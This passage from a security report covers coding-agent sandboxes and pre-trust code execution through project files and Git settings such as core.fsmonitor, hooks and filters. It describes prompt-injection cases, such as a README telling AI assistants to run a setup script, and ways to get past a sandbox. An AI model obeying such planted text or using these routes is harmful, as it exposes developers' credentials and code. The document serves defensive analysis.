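The network row describes ordinary interactive sessions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reviews the sites that a command needs. Cursor's *Terminal* describes network access as blocked by default, but also gives the built-in list as the default setting. That list includes `github.com`, which Anthropic gives as an example of a site too broad to allow safely, because a hostile command could use it to send data out.

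Claude Code and Cursor let sandboxed commands read most of the disk. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that this includes `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh/` unless users block them. Copilot CLI is stricter. It blocks most of the home folder and gives commands placeholders instead of the user's Git credentials, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces a placeholder with the real credential only when the command connects to an approved site. Claude Code offers a similar feature, but users have to configure it.

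Codex also recommends write access for folders under version control and read-only access for others, which is a rough way to account for where a project came from. It would recommend read-only access for a zip archive from a stranger, unless the archive included a Git history.

The sandbox may fail to start, for example if a Linux machine lacks a required package or has an old kernel. When this happens, Cursor goes back to asking for approval before it runs commands. Claude Code by default runs them without the sandbox, but users can make it exit instead by setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true`. Exiting is safer for anyone who relies on the sandbox, because they may not notice that it is missing. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the sandbox can fail silently when an agent runs inside a container.

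All these tools can also run a blocked command outside the sandbox. In an ordinary session, Claude Code asks the user first, but if the user already has a rule that allows the command, that rule also lets it run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Administrators can stop Claude Code from running commands this way by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. Cursor lets the user run the command once without restrictions or add it to a list of commands that always run that way.

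OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes letting everyday actions run freely inside the sandbox and stopping riskier ones for review. This should make prompts rarer and more informative. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. That is good evidence that the sandbox saves time, but it doesn't show whether users review the remaining prompts any better. Those prompts matter more than most because they are often requests to remove the sandbox's limits.

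In Cursor's tests, agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. The developers changed the error messages to name the restriction that had blocked the command, and agents then recovered much more often. In February 2026, about a third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran with the sandbox.

### What runs outside the sandbox

A sandbox around the agent's commands does not cover commands that the editor or the agent program starts from a project's files. If the greeting is an automatic task in `.vscode/tasks.json`, the editor runs it outside the agent's sandbox. The greeting hook in `.claude/settings.json` also runs outside the sandbox, because Claude Code runs hooks and local MCP servers with the user's full access even when its sandbox is on.

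The sandboxes in other editors have similar gaps. Zed says its sandbox has no effect on language servers, the built-in Git client or the regular terminal. VS Code's sandbox can cover MCP servers and language servers if the user configures it to, but it does not cover the agent's own file-editing tools.

A sandboxed command can also write to the project folder, where it could plant a task or hook for a program outside the sandbox to run later.

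Agent makers therefore block sandboxed commands from changing certain files inside the project. Claude Code protects its own settings, `.mcp.json`, the `.vscode` folder and several shell startup files. Users can't exempt any of these without turning off all the sandbox's file limits. Cursor protects `.vscode`, `.code-workspace` files and the JSON files in `.claude`, a competing product's folder.

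OpenAI's list for Codex is shorter and covers `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`, but not `.vscode`. A developer who runs Codex in a project and also opens it in VS Code therefore depends on VS Code's own permission for automatic tasks.

Git's folder is especially hard to protect because it contains Git's hooks, but an agent also needs to write there to commit its work. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, and Zed doesn't even let its agent request write access. Claude Code and Cursor protect only the hooks and the configuration file, so the agent can still commit. Copilot CLI makes the repository's Git metadata writable. Git can also start helper programs outside the sandbox, and this contributed to flaws disclosed later in 2026.

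These lists leave out ordinary source code, which the agent has to be able to change. Zed points out that an agent could put a harmful command in a Rust project's `build.rs` without leaving the sandbox. The command would run with the developer's full permissions when the developer compiled the program in an ordinary terminal. It might run even if the developer compiled nothing, because Rust's language server can run parts of a project's code while analysing it.

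In July 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that researchers had found gaps of this kind in leading coding agents.

### NVIDIA's controls and the routes they close

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends several more. The most important ones for project configuration are these:

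| Control | NVIDIA's rating | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved sites | Mandatory | Sending out secrets, or giving an attacker remote control |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Changing the user's startup files, personal settings or installed programs |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Planting a command for the editor or agent to run later |
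| Confine the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Letting a project's tasks, hooks and MCP servers use the developer's full access |

Blocking network access for the agent's commands would have stopped Mozilla's demonstration, in which the agent ran a command that fetched a second command from the researchers' server. To stop the attack that put a secret in a schema's web address, the network limits would have to cover the editor too, because the editor itself requested that address.

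Blocking writes outside the workspace would have stopped the Slack attack on Cursor, which added an MCP server to a file in the user's home folder. Rehberger's attack on Copilot changed a settings file inside the project, so stopping it would have required the rule on configuration files. The agent used its file-editing tools in both attacks, so a rule that applied only to shell commands would not have stopped either one.

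None of the three mandatory controls removes a command that is already in the project when the developer clones it. NVIDIA wrote its list mainly to address prompt injection, so its ratings make sense for that purpose. For a fake job test with an automatic task, confining the whole editor is the most useful of the four controls. The task still runs, but it can't reach the developer's keys or other projects if the sandbox excludes them.

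For Claude Code, Anthropic offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, which applies the limits to the whole agent, including hooks and MCP servers. It is still a research preview and takes some configuration. For example, Claude Code needs write access to its own folder in the user's home directory, but a hostile hook saved there could run without limits the next time the user started Claude Code without the runtime. Anthropic therefore tells users to block writes to the configuration files in that folder.

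VS Code can open a project inside a development container, which can hold the whole working environment. But a project can include its own container definition, so a developer examining a stranger's code should use a definition from somewhere else. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in such a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including the credentials for Codex.

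To reduce what an attacker would find, NVIDIA also recommends measures such as blocking reads outside the workspace, keeping real secrets away from the agent, and clearing out the sandbox regularly so that code and credentials don't build up. It also recommends that users approve every exception to the limits separately. Several of these products let users approve an action once and then allow the agent to repeat it, which NVIDIA considers inadequate.

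### One project on three machines

Suppose a developer receives a coding test from a recruiter. The project has an automatic task in `tasks.json`, and its README contains an instruction for AI assistants to run a setup script. Here, the task and the script only print the greeting, but an attacker could replace them with any program. The developer trusts the folder, allows automatic tasks and asks an agent to set up the project. The model follows the instruction in the README. The developer's laptop contains SSH keys, cloud credentials and an employer's source code.

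On the laptop without a sandbox, the task and the script both run with the developer's permissions. An attacker who controls either one can copy the keys, the credentials and the employer's code. They can also change the developer's startup files so that the malware runs again after the developer deletes the project. The stolen credentials may also let them into the employer's servers, even after the developer deletes the malware from the laptop.

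**On the laptop with a command sandbox**, the task gives the attacker the same access as before, because the editor starts it outside the sandbox. Only the setup script runs inside. If the developer had refused automatic tasks, the attacker would have had to rely on that script.

The product and its settings determine what the script can steal. In Claude Code, the script could read the SSH keys by default but could not send them to a new site unless the user or the classifier approved the connection. In VS Code, the sandbox would protect the keys, but the default network settings would let the script send out the contents of the project. The attacker already has the original test, so this leak would matter mainly if the developer had added tokens or other private material to the project. In either product, the script could also alter the project's source code, which would run outside the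 sandbox if the developer later ran it in an ordinary terminal.

**In a disposable virtual machine without credentials**, the task and the script both run without restrictions inside the machine. The attacker finds only the test project and the tools installed for it. They can use the machine's processing power and internet connection, and perhaps contact other devices on the developer's network if the settings allow it. They can't read the laptop's files unless the developer has connected one of its folders. Deleting the virtual machine removes anything they installed on it.

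The agent normally has to log in to a model provider, which makes it harder to keep credentials off the machine. Anthropic's cloud sessions handle a similar problem with GitHub tokens by using a proxy that keeps the real token outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a credential with narrower access. A developer without such a proxy could use a separate API key with a low spending limit and cancel it after the test.

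The finished project may still contain the automatic task and anything the attacker's script added. If the developer copies the folder to the laptop and runs the project there, the attacker gets the access that the virtual machine had prevented. It is safer to submit the test from inside the virtual machine, using an account created for that purpose.

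## August to October 2026: Commands that run before the trust question

When a coding agent starts in a project, it reads settings, checks which branch the developer is on and finds out which files have changed. Some of these checks can run a program that the project's files specify. If the agent makes such a check before the user answers the trust prompt, refusing is too late to stop the program.

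This is pre-trust execution, a mistake in the order of steps. The check may be reasonable, and few users would notice if the agent made it a few seconds later. An early case was Claude Code's MCP flaw of 2025, in which a project's server started before the user had answered the dialog. Pre-trust execution harms users who would have refused to trust the project as well as those who accept.

Code can also run after the user trusts a project but before they type a request. Datadog Security Labs found that in Codex, a project's hooks get a second trust review at that stage, but its MCP servers start without one. The user may not have expected the servers to start, but they have at least answered the trust question.

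### A setup step in Cursor

In July 2026, Francisco Rosales of the security company Manifold found a clear case of pre-trust execution involving worktrees in Cursor's command-line agent. A worktree is a second working copy of a repository in its own folder, which the agent can create to keep its changes separate from the files the developer is editing. A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks, so the agent runs a setup step to restore installed packages and compiled code.

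In the Cursor editor, teams list setup commands in `.cursor/worktrees.json`. One example, from a user in the Cursor forum thread *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, is `pnpm install`, which downloads a project's JavaScript packages.

The command-line agent read its setup commands from a file in the same `.cursor` folder and passed them to a shell. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, the agent did this without checking the commands and before asking whether the user trusted the repository. Git tracks the setup file, so cloning the repository also downloads it. If the file had contained `echo Hello from this project`, the greeting would have appeared before the developer could refuse.

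Cursor's code also turned the sandbox off for the setup step, even when a developer started the agent with the sandbox option on. Whoever wrote the setup file could therefore use a feature meant to isolate the agent to run commands with the developer's full permissions.

Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July. On 23 July Cursor released a build that moved the setup step behind the trust prompt. On 29 July it closed the report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact. Cursor published no advisory, and its July changelog does not list the build. Manifold published its findings on 10 August.

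Developers who use worktrees need build 2026.07.23-e383d2b or later, or they can start the agent with an option that skips the setup. The setup step still runs outside the sandbox after the update, so a trusted project can run its setup commands without limits.

### Cursor's reasons for closing the report

The reasons Cursor gave Manifold were that an attacker would need the user to clone or open a hostile repository, and that the report had not demonstrated a way to bypass workspace trust.

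The first reason matches the bug bounty policy Cursor set out in its reply to Mindgard. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. It also pointed to CVE-2025-64109, a flaw from the previous year with the same precondition. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) explains that Cursor's command-line agent started an MCP server from a cloned project's `.cursor/mcp.json` without warning. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and Cursor fixed it in September 2025. The worktree feature came out five months later with the same weakness. Manifold argued that only the file containing the command had changed, and it is hard to see why one case deserved a CVE and the other no advisory.

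Cursor's second reason is slightly stronger. Someone who starts an agent in a folder and asks for a worktree probably intends to trust the folder, so a trust prompt would not have changed the outcome for most users. But the prompt exists for the few who would have refused. Cursor's fix made the setup step run only after the user accepts the prompt, which makes sense only if the prompt was supposed to cover that step.

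The label matters because security teams check the versions on their machines against published advisories, and in this case there was no advisory. Cursor had published advisories for the same pattern twice before.

Waiting for consent does annoy people. The forum user reported it as a bug when version 3.1.17 of the Cursor editor asked for approval before running the setup commands, which had previously run automatically.

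### How Git comes to run a project's program

On 1 September 2026, Manifold reported a problem it named GitSpawn, which affected seven agents because all of them call Git.

Every Git repository has a hidden folder called `.git`, which contains the project's history and a configuration file for that copy of the repository. An ordinary one might include these lines:

```ini
[core]
    fsmonitor = true
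[remote "origin"]
    url = https://example.com/team/project.git
```

The `fsmonitor` setting makes Git faster in large projects. Git normally checks every file in the project when a developer runs `git status` to see what has changed. With the value `true`, Git's built-in monitor keeps track of changes instead. Whoever writes the configuration file can also set the value to a command, which Git runs, expecting a list of changed files in return.

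Agents run `git status` and `git diff` in the background, usually at startup, to give the model the current branch and a list of changed files. The developer paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, quotes Rosales's explanation that the agent's own code starts Git, so "the permission model never sees it". The command runs with the user's permissions and outside the agent's sandbox. No approval prompt appears, because the model did not request the command.

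In someone else's copy of a repository, `git status` can start any program that the configuration names. Anthropic lists it, alongside `ls` and `cat`, among the read-only commands that Claude Code runs without asking. Most developers also think of it as read-only, which is true in a repository they set up themselves.

### An ordinary clone does not carry the configuration

When a developer clones a repository, Git creates a new `.git/config` on their machine. Cloning, fetching and pulling do not copy the remote one. GitSpawn therefore works only if someone receives the project as a folder with its original `.git` directory intact, such as through a zip archive, a shared drive, a synchronised folder or a USB stick. According to paddo, every demonstration in Manifold's post used a zip.

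This rules out the most common way of getting a stranger's code, including through the links that the recruiters in Contagious Interview sent to candidates. But a recruiter could send a zip file instead, and candidates are used to receiving files by email.

Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) says in its headline that cloning a repository is safe but being handed one is not. This is true of GitSpawn but too broad as general advice, because the Cursor worktree flaw worked with an ordinary clone.

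GitLab (2026) points out that an agent that has followed planted text could also write the setting into a repository the developer cloned normally, if nothing stops it from changing `.git/config`.

A developer who has received a folder should read `.git/config` in a plain text editor before running Git there. Running `git status` would start the command, and entering the folder in a terminal whose prompt displays the branch name might also start it. If the history doesn't matter, deleting the `.git` folder first removes the danger.

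Some of the published advice does not work. The AI-generated recommendations in the OpenCVE database include setting `core.fsmonitor` to an empty value in the user's global Git configuration. A repository's own settings override the global ones, so the hostile value would still apply.

### Seven agents

Manifold found eight flaws in seven agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports when the commands ran and which companies had released fixes by 1 September, when Manifold tested four of the flaws again:

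| Agent | When the project's command ran | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, `ultrareview` command | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Still present in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | While Codex collected information about the repository | Fixed in 0.131.0 (command line) |
| goose | When the user ran `goose review`, before any contact with the model | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
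| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Still present in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user had logged in | Still present in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | On the user's first keystroke | Still present in 1.0.13 |

The seventh agent was Cursor's, and Cursor had also released a fix. Manifold said it had found the same pattern in other agents but did not name them.

Alibaba's security team accepted the report on Qwen Code but had not yet fixed the flaw. xAI, which makes Grok Build, closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of an earlier report, which it had closed as informative. Manifold tried six times, through five channels, to reach the makers of Hermes Agent but got no assessment.

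By paddo's count, five of the eight reports were duplicates. When several researchers find the same flaw independently within a few weeks, attackers can probably find it too, but there is little sign that any have used it. For one of the related Codex flaws, the threat database OffSeq had recorded no reported exploitation as of 1 December 2026, though it includes a warning that a lack of evidence does not prove safety.

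### OpenAI's three records

OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex on the day Manifold published GitSpawn, crediting three unrelated groups of researchers. Each concerns a different Git setting.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers `core.fsmonitor` in both the command-line and desktop versions of Codex. The other two vulnerabilities affect only the desktop app. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) covers `core.hooksPath`, which sets the folder where Git looks for hooks. A project could point it to a folder of the attacker's scripts, and Codex's automatic Git operations could then run one of them.

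OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) involves Git filters, programs that convert a file's contents when Git stores or restores it. Teams use them, for example, to store short pointers in the repository in place of very large files. A project could name its own program as a filter and use the `attr.tree` setting to make Git apply it. The program ran without a trust prompt when the user opened the folder in Codex Desktop.

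This last flaw has a severity score of 9.8, against 7.3 for the others. The difference probably exaggerates the danger. The 9.8 is based on an attack over the network that needs no action from the user, but according to the record's own description, the user has to open a prepared repository.

The reports of the two desktop flaws came from Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack widely used products for prizes. Zero Day Initiative credits Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs with the filter attack (*(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting*, 2026) and Sina Kheirkhah of the Summoning Team with the one that used hooks. OpenAI received both reports on 2 June. Codex Desktop users need version 26.519.22136 on macOS and 26.519.21041 on Windows, or 26.519.2081.0 if they installed the Windows app from the Microsoft Store.

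### A flaw that editors had already fixed

VS Code had the same problem in 2021. Workspace Trust was new, and the editor still ran `git status` in folders that the user had not trusted. Microsoft fixed this (CVE-2021-43891) in version 1.63.1 by running no Git operations until the user trusts the folder. JetBrains fixed its editors in version 2021.3.1.

In March 2022 the researcher Justin Steven published a detailed account of how to abuse `core.fsmonitor`, with a list of affected programs. He also recorded that Git's developers regarded settings that name commands as features and had no plans to change them. Their position is understandable, because teams rely on these settings and Git cannot determine who wrote a configuration file. But it means every program that calls Git in an unfamiliar folder has to protect itself.

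Git did add one protection in October 2022, a setting called `safe.bareRepository`. A bare repository contains Git's data without a working copy of the files. Someone can hide one in a subfolder of an ordinary project, and cloning the project copies it too, because Git treats it as normal files. The protection is off by default, but when the setting is `explicit`, Git refuses to use a bare repository it finds inside a project.

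Many people recommend this setting as an answer to GitSpawn, so the security company grith tested it. In grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, a harmless command in a repository's `fsmonitor` setting created a marker file. It ran under Git's defaults and again with `safe.bareRepository` turned on. It did not run when grith told Git to ignore the repository's value for that one call:

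```
git -c core.fsmonitor= status
```

Unlike the global setting, the `-c` option overrides the repository's own configuration. The 2022 protection is still worth turning on, but it covers only the hidden repositories.

### Fixed in Claude Code, and back again

In 2025, Nizry found that Claude Code ran `git status` before showing its trust dialog. Anthropic stopped this in version 2.0.34, released on 5 November. Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the dialog.

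None of them was obviously dangerous, and Nizry's first attempts to exploit them failed. One idea depended on the program that Git uses to display long output in a terminal, but Claude Code captures Git's output, so Git never started that program. Nizry eventually succeeded with `git log`, which can verify the signatures on commits. The repository's configuration can turn on this verification and choose the program that performs it. Anthropic blocked this method by version 2.0.71 in December.

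On 26 June 2026 Manifold reported that Claude Code was again running a repository's `fsmonitor` command at startup. Manifold had confirmed this in version 2.1.193, released the day before. Anthropic released a fix within three days. In July Manifold reported another route, through `claude ultrareview`, a paid command that reviews code in the cloud. Anthropic already had an internal ticket for it, but the route still worked on 1 September.

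The history of the first fix comes from Nizry's research, and the evidence that the flaw returned from Manifold's tests. Anthropic does not seem to have explained publicly what happened. paddo read the changelog for version 2.0.34 and for every version from 2.1.196 on, and found no mention of Git or the trust dialog. The flaw may have returned because old code came back or because a new feature added another call to Git.

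Manifold says that `ultrareview` uses a dangerous setting that this command "does not strip". From this, paddo infers that Anthropic was removing dangerous settings from individual Git calls, whereas VS Code doesn't run Git until the user has trusted the folder. Nizry says Anthropic's earlier patches delayed risky steps until after consent. Both could be right about different versions. Removing settings from individual calls is a weak defence because developers have to remember to do it each time they add a feature that calls Git.

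The startup route now seems to be closed. paddo tested version 2.1.259 of Claude Code in unattended mode in an untrusted folder, using a script that would leave a timestamp if it ran. The script did not run. By 9 September, grith had found that versions 2.1.263 and later contain options to blank `core.fsmonitor`, disable hooks and turn on Git's 2022 protection. These findings don't establish that the `ultrareview` route is closed, because that route uses a different setting, which Manifold has not named.

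Two other flaws in Claude Code involved worktrees:

- **CVE-2026-40068:** a worktree contains a small file that points to the main repository. Vulners' *CVE-2026-40068 Claude Code arbitrary code execution via git worktree commondir* explains that Claude Code used this file, without checking it, to decide whether the user had trusted the folder. A hostile repository could point to a folder the user had trusted earlier. Versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 had this flaw, which let a project answer the trust question on the user's behalf.
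- **CVE-2026-55607:** Rapid7 describes an attack that used planted text, misleading file links and `fsmonitor` to overwrite files in the user's home folder from inside Claude Code's macOS sandbox. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

### DeepSeek-Reasonix and the setting without a fixed name

Agent makers who know about `fsmonitor` can switch it off, but Git has many other settings that name a program to run. GitLab's researchers showed in October 2026 why blocking these settings one at a time is unreliable.

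Researchers studied DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop program for working with Git alongside an AI coding assistant. Its developers had taken more care than most. The program ran all its Git commands through one piece of code that turned off `core.fsmonitor` and automatic maintenance. When it displayed a diff (a comparison between two versions of a file), it also disabled external comparison programs and text converters. The developers noted in a code comment that the filters Git runs before storing or comparing a file were still a danger.

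Two files control such a filter. `.gitattributes`, an ordinary file in the project, sets which filter applies to which files, and `.git/config` sets the command that the filter runs. The name of the command setting includes the filter's name, which the project's author chooses. A program can blank `core.fsmonitor` because that setting has the same name in every repository, but a fixed list of settings to blank can't cover every name an author might give a filter.

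To produce a diff, Git passes the developer's copy of the file through the filter. So clicking on a file to see what had changed could run the attacker's command, despite all the protections. GitLab ran the same Git command as the program with a harmless filter, and the filter ran twice, once for each side of the comparison.

In GitLab's test, `git status` did not run the filter. Relying on that in general would be unwise, because OpenAI's record describes a filter that ran while Codex Desktop was checking the status of a project's files.

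As with GitSpawn, cloning a repository copies `.gitattributes` but not `.git/config`, so the attacker has to deliver the whole folder or change the configuration later. GitLab reported the weakness to the program's developers on 27 August. They accepted the report on 29 September and released a fix the next day, in Studio 2.21.0 and version 1.39.3 of the npm package. GitLab says that several other widely used agents have the same weakness and that it will publish the details as each maker releases a fix.

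### Safer ways to call Git

The most reliable remedy for pre-trust execution is to wait until the user has trusted the folder before starting Git, as Microsoft chose to do in 2021. Developers then don't need to know which settings are dangerous. Nizry recommends the same wait for any step that runs commands or loads risky configuration. Waiting has little effect on startup. An agent that only needs to display the branch name before the folder is trusted can usually read it from `.git/HEAD`, a one-line text file, without starting Git.

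Delaying Git doesn't protect someone who then trusts the folder, and many people will trust a zip from a client or a colleague. GitLab's preferred solution, which also covers this case, is for programs to avoid Git's filters and converters altogether. A program can read a file's stored contents with `git cat-file` or `git show` and compare the two versions in its own code, so that no filter runs, whatever its name.

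If a program has to use Git's ordinary commands, GitLab wants it to override every relevant setting on every call. These are the ones it lists, which are also worth looking for in a `.git/config` that came with someone else's folder:

| Setting | What the program it names normally does |
|---|---|
| `core.fsmonitor` | Reports which files have changed |
| `core.hooksPath` | Names a folder of scripts that Git runs at set moments |
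| `core.pager` | Displays long output one screen at a time |
| `core.editor` | Opens a text editor for commit messages |
| `core.sshCommand` | Connects to a remote server |
| `diff.external` | Compares two versions of a file |
| `filter.<name>.clean` and `filter.<name>.smudge` | Convert files as Git stores or restores them |

The program first has to collect every filter name in use. GitLab mentions looking in the project's `.gitattributes`, a second attributes file inside `.git`, and the user's and system's own files. That is a lot of work for one call, and a program that misses a file is exposed again. Turning off all filters would also break projects that depend on them, such as those that store large files elsewhere.

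An operating-system sandbox can limit the damage if it encloses Git and everything Git starts. grith tested this with its own product, which supervises the agent's whole process tree. When a hostile `fsmonitor` command tried to copy a decoy SSH key, the product paused the command before it could read the file and asked for approval. grith has a commercial interest in this result, but the result follows from the product's coverage, which includes the Git calls that the agent makes for itself.
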